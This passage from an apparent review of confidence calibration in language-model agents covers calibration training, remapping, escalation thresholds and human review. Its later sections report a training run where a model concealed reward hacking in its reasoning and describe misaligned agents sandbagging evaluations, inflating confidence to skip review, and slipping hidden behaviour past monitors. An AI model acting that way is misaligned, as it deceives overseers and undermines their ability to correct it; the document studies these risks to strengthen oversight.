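Hathidara then trained the agent on its own live attempts in ALFWorld, with four versions of the calibration reward. ECE over all steps fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Task success stayed at about 20%.

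Much of the fall in ECE came from the agent learning that success was rare. The untrained agent's average confidence was 48%, although only 5.7% of its steps belonged to successful attempts. After training, the average was 8% to 16%. The Brier score fell from 0.25 to between 0.044 and 0.054, but an agent that always reported its own success rate would score in the same range. The version with the middle term above had an average confidence of 16% and an ECE of 0.115, so the term's bias may explain much of its remaining error.

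The agent did learn something more in the first three steps, where a step's position in the attempt is almost useless for predicting success. Pooled AUROC for these steps rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the tenth of these steps with the highest reported confidence, the share that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

This improvement came mainly from better predicting which tasks the agent would fail. Before the first action had produced any feedback, pooled AUROC rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70, but the agent still couldn't distinguish good attempts from bad ones at the same task. Hathidara had chosen in advance to use within-task AUROC over the first three steps as the main test, and no version of the reward significantly improved it.

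Live training in TextWorld looked more promising, though the trained agent was still at about chance. Within-task AUROC over the first three steps rose by 0.07 in a paired comparison, but the average was only 0.48 before training and 0.51 after it. More of the agent's replies also contained a readable confidence after training, and Hathidara could not separate the effect of this change from that of the calibration reward.

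In ALFWorld, the pooled AUROC of a 14-billion-parameter model rose from 0.70 to 0.73, a difference that chance could explain. Both models are small and date from 2024, and each version of the live training ran only once, so it is unknown whether a stronger agent would learn to recognise its failing attempts.

### Training compared with remapping

If the only problem is that the percentages are too high or too low, remapping them takes much less work. It doesn't change the model's answers, so it can't reduce task success. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), simple rescaling cut one small model's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.189 to 0.037. The choice of formula can matter. For another model, which reported only a few different values, temperature scaling (adjusting all confidence by a single constant) raised ECE from 0.093 to 0.144, while Platt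 scaling lowered it to 0.007.

A low ECE after training is therefore weak evidence that the training was worthwhile. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) found that once labelled outcomes were available, remapping gave nearly every confidence method a low ECE, which left AUROC as the main difference between them. Remapping that keeps the reports in order can't improve AUROC. When there is little signal, it just squeezes the reports together. In *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026), temperature scaling pushed all of a Llama model's reports to between 44% and 56%.

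Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, wanted a confidence threshold above which at least 75% of a model's answers to medical exam questions would be right. After training on correctness alone, even the model's most confident answers were right only 66.6% of the time. Temperature scaling lowered the model's confidence but didn't change this figure.

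Training can improve how well a system's confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, especially if the reward targets that ranking. Luo and colleagues rank a batch of responses by confidence and give larger rewards and penalties to the more confident ones. In a batch of four, the penalty for a mistake would be 0.25 at the bottom of the ranking and 2.08 at the top. On the medical questions, 78.9% of the answers above the threshold were right, compared with 72.2% for RLCR, but these percentages are based on only about 38 and 18 answers out of 1,273. On HotpotQA, the model trained with the ranking reward also selected answers better than the RLCR model did, but its calibration error was much higher (an ECE of 0.24 against 0.05).

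After training, remapping can correct the confidence percentages. In *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026), models trained repeatedly on their own outputs had an AUROC of 0.750 with a modified training loss, compared with 0.699 for standard training. Remapping lowered the modified version's ECE from 0.147 to 0.094, about the same as with standard training, and preserved its AUROC advantage. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) found that remapping improved trained confidence further in some cases, but not consistently.

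A separate judge falls between the two approaches. It leaves the original model unchanged, but it can change how answers rank by confidence because it learns from more than the reported number. Its success depends on the information it is given. Damani and colleagues used a full language model that read the question and the solution, and it worked well. Ma and colleagues used a small network that received only statistics of the generated tokens, and it barely improved calibration.

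### How well the training transfers

A model's confidence percentages seem to transfer to new tasks less well than its ranking of answers by confidence. After RLCR training on HotpotQA, calibration error (ECE) was 0.03 on that dataset and 0.21 on six others, while AUROC, which measures the ranking, was nearly the same (0.69 and 0.68). But when Luo and colleagues repeated this training and tested on other datasets, their RLCR model was slightly worse than the untrained model at picking out answers to trust, with an average error of 0.46 against 0.44 across all thresholds.

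Yang and colleagues' delegation training carried over from mathematics to programming. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B attempted every programming problem. After training only on mathematics, it delegated 17% of them, and its decision score rose from 0.36 to 0.64. It still attempted far more problems than it could solve in one try (83% against 58%), which the lenient rule for mathematics would encourage. Hathidara trained the agent separately in each environment, so his results don't show whether training on household tasks would improve its confidence reports in a text game.

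Liu and colleagues' review treats it as an open question whether such skills are general or task-specific. The reinforcement learning studies here used open models with at most 14 billion weights, so they provide little evidence about the largest current models.

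## Using confidence to decide when people should step in

The engineer in the opening example had a patch for the login service and an estimated 92% chance that it worked. The patch could go live at once, or a person could read it first. Escalation means handing such a decision to a person instead of letting the system make it. Whether to escalate depends on how likely the system is to be right, how much harm an error would do, and how much effort a review would take.

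### The escalation rule

Let $c_e$ be the cost of an error that nobody reviews and $c_r$ the cost of a review, and assume for now that a review catches every error. If the system is right with probability $p$, acting alone costs $(1-p)c_e$ on average, while a review costs $c_r$ either way. Acting alone is cheaper when

$$(1-p)\,c_e < c_r, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > 1 - \frac{c_r}{c_e}.$$

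If an error means a loss of 10 and a review means a loss of 1, the system should act alone only when its confidence is above 90%. The login patch just passes, because if the 92% is right, acting alone has an expected loss of 0.8, compared with 1 for a review. *Act or Escalate* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the same rule and proves that no other threshold does as well when confidence is calibrated, and that a constant bias in either direction raises the expected loss.

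Suppose a system reports 95% confidence on a task where its true chance of success is 60%. At the reported confidence, the expected cost of acting alone would be 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, so the system skips the review. The true expected cost is 0.4 × 10 = 4. If the system instead reports 60% when its true chance is 95%, it triggers a review that costs 1, when acting alone would have had an expected cost of 0.5. With these costs, an unnecessary review adds at most 1 to the expected cost, while wrongly skipping a review can add up to 9.

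Real reviewers miss things. If a reviewer catches only a share $r$ of the errors, the threshold becomes

$$p > 1 - \frac{c_r}{r\,c_e}.$$

The confidence threshold for review drops from 90% to 80% when the reviewer catches only half the errors, because each review prevents fewer of them. Review is never worthwhile if the reviewer catches 10% of errors or fewer.

Confidence thresholds are hard to validate when errors are very expensive. If an error costs as much as 1,000 reviews, the system should act without review only when its confidence is above 99.9%. It takes about 3,000 successes in a row to support a claim that a system is that reliable, and few developers will have such a record for an action like deleting a customer database. A fixed rule that a person must approve the action is then safer than any confidence threshold.

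### Risk–coverage curves

Coverage is the share of tasks that a system handles alone, and risk is the error rate among those tasks. If $n(t)$ of $N$ tasks have a confidence of at least $t$, and $e(t)$ of those are errors, then

$$\text{coverage}(t) = \frac{n(t)}{N}, \qquad \text{risk}(t) = \frac{e(t)}{n(t)}.$$

Plotting risk against coverage at every threshold gives a risk–coverage curve. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, fails 20 of them and reports only three levels of confidence.

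| Reported confidence | Tasks | Failures | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 50 | 1 | 98% |
| 95% | 30 | 4 | 87% |
| 91% | 20 | 15 | 25% |

With the same costs as before, and a reviewer who catches everything, its possible thresholds compare as follows.

| The agent acts alone on | Coverage | Risk | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tasks | 0% | none | 100 |
| Reports of 99% | 50% | 2% | 60 |
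| Reports of 95% or more | 80% | 6% | 70 |
| All tasks | 100% | 20% | 200 |

The best threshold saves 40 compared with reviewing everything. An agent that also failed 20 tasks but gave every task the same confidence would save nothing, because any threshold would send either all of its tasks to review or none. With perfect discrimination, a person would review only the 20 failures, at a cost of 20. Discrimination therefore determines how much review an agent's confidence can save.

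The right threshold depends on how well calibrated the reports are. All three of this agent's reports exceed 90%, so applying the rule directly means reviewing nothing, which costs twice as much as reviewing everything. An evaluator with a record of outcomes could remap the reports to 98%, 87% and 25%, or raise the threshold to 97% instead. Either change reduces the cost to 60 without changing the curve, which depends only on the order of the reports.

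Reviewing the 30 tasks in the middle group, which fail 13% of the time, costs 30 and prevents four errors that would cost 40. Choosing the widest coverage with an average risk below 10%, which here is 80%, would leave those tasks unreviewed.

This agent's AUROC is about 0.90, while the coding agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested had AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.64. When an agent's success rate is low, it also takes stronger evidence to justify letting it act alone. For an agent that completes 35% of its tasks, a confidence report is strong enough only if it is about 17 times as common among successes as among failures. An agent with an AUROC near 0.6 will rarely produce such a report, so a person would have to review nearly everything.

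### How models decide when to escalate

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured where language models set the threshold by default. They tested eight models from four families on records of real decisions. The models predicted whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. A fifth task, about whom a self-driving car should save in an accident, was a side test.

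Each model made a prediction and then chose whether to implement it or escalate. To separate this choice from the model's estimate of its own reliability, the researchers supplied an accuracy figure from a simple statistical model. For example, a prompt might include the fact that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The researchers fitted a line relating this figure to how often the model escalated, and took the accuracy at which it escalated half the time as its implicit threshold. The last column shows how bad an error would have to be to justify each threshold.

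| Model | Implicit threshold | Justified if an error costs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 reviews |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 reviews |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 reviews |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 reviews |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 reviews |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 reviews |
| Llama 3.3 70B | above 100% | no finite cost |
| Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% | no finite cost |

For the last two models, the fitted line implies that they would escalate more than half the time even when the prediction is certain to be right. Neither size nor model family predicted the threshold. These prompts gave no costs, so no threshold was correct and the spread isn't in itself an error. But a company that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini and kept its instructions would get a system that acts without escalating at much lower confidence.

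The researchers also inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy. They removed the statistical hint, measured how often the model escalated, and found the stated accuracy that had produced the same rate earlier. These estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while actual accuracy averaged 75% to 80%. GPT-5-mini's estimate was close to its actual accuracy on average (80% against 78%), but only because large errors cancelled out. In individual conditions, its estimate was up to 38 points too low on loans and up to 27 points too high on toxic comments. The method assumes that a model responds to its own uncertainty as it does to a stated accuracy, which nobody has checked.

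In the self-driving task, models escalated between 68% and 100% of the time, with or without the hint. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju interpret this as appropriate uncertainty about moral dilemmas. But the stated accuracy had little effect on how often the models escalated, so the cause could equally be a general tendency to defer on sensitive topics.

Next, they tried to move the thresholds by telling two models that a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating, which makes 75% confidence the right threshold. They then counted how often each model made the right choice.

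| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, minimal reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs helped Qwen little unless it could also reason at length. Fine-tuning worked far better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that showed how to take the accuracy from the prompt, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with 1. The model then chose correctly almost every time, including on the film task, which they had left out of training.

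That result is less impressive than it looks because the prompt told the model its own accuracy, which is the hardest part of the problem. Without that hint, the trained model made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and calculated correctly from it. Its overall score fell to about 84%, and to between 48% and 68% at a cost ratio of 4, where the exact accuracy matters most. Training had improved the model's control but not its knowledge of its own accuracy.

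The models that Barkan and colleagues tested chose more consistently, but their prompt stated the payoffs. In *Act or Escalate*, the widest differences appeared when the models had to guess the payoffs. An organisation deploying an agent can state the payoffs in the prompt or apply the threshold in ordinary software, but neither step corrects an agent that reports 95% confidence when it should report 60%.

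### What people make of a model's confidence

Often no software applies a threshold, and users decide whether to trust an answer after reading it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people do this. Participants saw a question with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. They never saw the model's confidence, which the researchers took from its token probabilities.

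| Model and questions | AUROC of the model's confidence | AUROC of people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

So the models had usable information about their errors, but most of it never reached the reader. People's estimates were less well calibrated than the models' confidence and were mostly too high on the multiple-choice questions.

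In a second experiment, the researchers varied how sure the explanation sounded and how long it was. Readers responded sensibly to "I am not sure" and "I am somewhat sure". They also trusted long explanations more than short ones, although length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. A verbose model could therefore gain trust without becoming more accurate.

Matching the wording to the model's confidence narrowed both gaps. Steyvers and colleagues found this by going back to the second experiment and keeping only the ratings where the wording happened to fit the model's confidence. They didn't show matched explanations to a new group, so the benefit still needs to be tested directly. The models are also old, and the researchers chose questions to cover a wide range of confidence, which makes errors more common than in everyday use.

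The same study suggests that human reviewers may not be reliable. On the multiple-choice questions, participants gave their own answers after seeing the model's. With GPT-3.5, they were right 51% of the time and the model 52%. When participants overruled a model, they were right 33% of the time, while the answers they rejected had been right 39% of the time. Most participants lacked expert knowledge of the subjects, and escalating to such reviewers adds work without removing errors. Whoever sets the escalation rule therefore needs to measure the reviewer's accuracy as well as the system's.

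Evidence from robotics is more encouraging. *EmbodiedMonitor* cites experiments by Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed in which a robot assessed its abilities before a task. The assessments helped operators decide whether to let the robot work alone or take over, and improved the team's performance. *EmbodiedMonitor* also cites a 2025 study by Warmsley and colleagues, *Self-assessment in machines boosts human trust*. Greater trust is a benefit only where it is warranted, so the quality of the operators' decisions is a better measure.

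*EmbodiedMonitor* advises against showing operators an agent's raw confidence, which was too high in all eight models it tested. It proposes rescaling the confidence and using it to trigger a second check or a human takeover. The agents' verdicts on their finished tasks ranked the runs fairly well, with AUROCs from 0.69 to 0.86. But even after rescaling, their calibration error was 9% to 14%, about as large as the gap between a 90% threshold and certainty. The verdicts would therefore be more useful for choosing which runs to check first than for deciding which can go unchecked.

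### Errors that occur together and conditions that change

The escalation rule minimises average loss, which can hide the risk of rare disasters. Suppose each of 100 tasks has a 95% chance of success. If failures are independent, more than ten tasks fail only about 1% of the time. If all 100 tasks depend on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, they all fail together 5% of the time. Confidence is calibrated in both cases, and the average is five failures, but a team that can repair only ten failures a day could not cope with 100. Copies of one model working across a company are likely to share such assumptions.

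Shared errors also weaken self-checks. Two reviewers who each miss 20% of faults together miss 4% if their mistakes are independent, but 20% if they miss the same ones. An agent that rates its own work is closer to the second case.

A threshold based on past outcomes also goes out of date when the tasks get harder or the developer updates the model. This change may go unnoticed if the agent acts alone whenever its confidence is above 90%, because nobody checks those tasks, and they are the ones where overconfidence causes harm.

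Reviewing a random sample of the unreviewed work is a remedy that takes little effort. If an agent completes 400 tasks alone and a person checks 5% of them, the person reviews 20 tasks. They would find about one failure if the agent's true success rate is 95%, and about eight if it is 60%. The sample has to be random, because checking only the tasks the agent was least confident about would miss its confident mistakes.

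### Rewards that distort the report

A confidence report that decides whether a person steps in also affects whatever the system gains from avoiding a review. Suppose training rewards an agent with the Brier score, plus a small bonus $b$ for finishing a task without help. Reporting $q$ when the true chance is $p$ costs $(q-p)^2$ on average. With a threshold of 90%, an agent below it does better by reporting 90% whenever

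$$(0.9 - p)^2 < b.$$

A bonus of only 0.01 is enough to reward a system for exaggerating its confidence on every task where its true chance of success is between 80% and 90%. Although the Brier score is proper, adding the bonus makes the combined reward improper. This distorts the system's reported confidence just below the threshold, where accuracy matters most to the decision. A developer could create such a bonus accidentally, for instance by training on ratings from users who dislike interruptions.

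Google has reported a case in which penalizing a model's written reasoning made the reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to this reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a high score without properly doing the task. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

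Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone monitoring only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was hacking less. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

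This was one small run, separate from any production model, and at the end the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its hacks. It also concerned reasoning in words, so applying the result to numerical confidence is an inference. But the mechanism should be the same. If admitting a problem lowers a model's reward, the model can improve its score by fixing the problem or by no longer mentioning it, and the second is often easier.

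Calibration training rewards a model for stating confidence that matches its results, so it depends on those results being graded accurately. If the grader accepts faulty patches that look tidy, the model will learn to predict the grader's approval. It could then report 95% confidence in a patch that has a 60% chance of being correct, and tests that use the same grader would not reveal the overconfidence.

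### The case for and against better self-assessment

When a system tries to do what its users want, better self-assessment lets people review fewer tasks and still catch more of the errors. But Barkan and colleagues point out that the same ability could make a misused or misaligned agent more effective.

Their example of misuse is a cyberattack, where one failed action can alert the defenders. An attacker therefore has as much reason as an engineer to want an agent that attempts only the tasks it is most confident about. The invented agent in the tables above would fail 20 times if it attempted everything, but only once if it attempted just its 50 most confident tasks.

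A misaligned agent, meaning one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, could use self-assessment against its evaluators. It might sandbag, which means deliberately scoring below its ability on a test, perhaps to appear harmless. To hit a chosen score, it has to predict which questions it can answer. Suppose it aims for 45% and expects to be right on 90% of the questions it tries, so it tries half and deliberately fails the rest. If it is actually right on only 60% of those it tries, it scores 30%. Barkan and colleagues expect current models to undershoot by enough for evaluators to notice. They make a similar argument about agents that might evade oversight or acquire resources, where a failed attempt has bad consequences for the agent.

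On this view, overconfidence offers some accidental protection, but it is a poor safeguard. Barkan and colleagues warn that calibration could improve quickly, and the same overconfidence causes ordinary failures every day. They propose measuring a model's confidence before it tries to get hidden behaviour past a monitor, which would show how well it can choose when to try.

Accurate self-assessment helps overseers only if the system reports it honestly, but an agent can use it without reporting it. This favours methods that add the accuracy outside the agent. Remapping, for example, gives the overseer more accurate percentages without changing the agent's self-assessment. A separate judge can improve discrimination in the same way, provided that the agent doesn't receive its verdicts as feedback.

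### Independent checks and fixed points for approval

An agent's self-report takes almost no effort to get and is available for any task, including those with no test. It works well alongside an independent check, which takes more effort and covers fewer tasks but is less likely to be wrong in the same cases as the agent.

Suppose an agent's calibrated confidence in a patch is 80%, too low to act alone. A test suite from another team passes every correct patch and catches 70% of faulty ones. If the patch passes, the chance that it is correct rises to

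$$\frac{0.8}{0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.3} \approx 0.93,$$

which is above the threshold. If the agent wrote the tests itself and built the same misunderstanding into them, they might catch only 10% of the faults. Passing them would then raise the figure to just 82%, and a person should still look.

Governments and companies have mostly based human intervention on the kind of action an agent takes, rather than on its confidence. Singapore's governance framework for AI agents calls for organisations to define checkpoints for human approval, including high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits set by the user. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks. Rules like these still work when the agent is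 confidently wrong, because they don't depend on its confidence. However, they treat an agent's best and worst attempts at the same action alike.

Systems can also send more approval requests than people will read. Anthropic and Perplexity have both warned of approval fatigue, in which users get so used to confirmation prompts that they approve actions without looking. Anthropic has found that experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt the agent more often, so some of their oversight shifts from approving actions in advance to watching the agent work.

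In the escalation rule, fatigue lowers $r$, the share of errors that a reviewer catches. If too many routine requests cut $r$ from 100% to 50%, every review loses half its value, including reviews of important tasks. Irreversible and very costly actions can still always require approval. For the remaining tasks, the system's confidence can determine which ones go to a reviewer, and random audits can catch mistakes the system was confident about.
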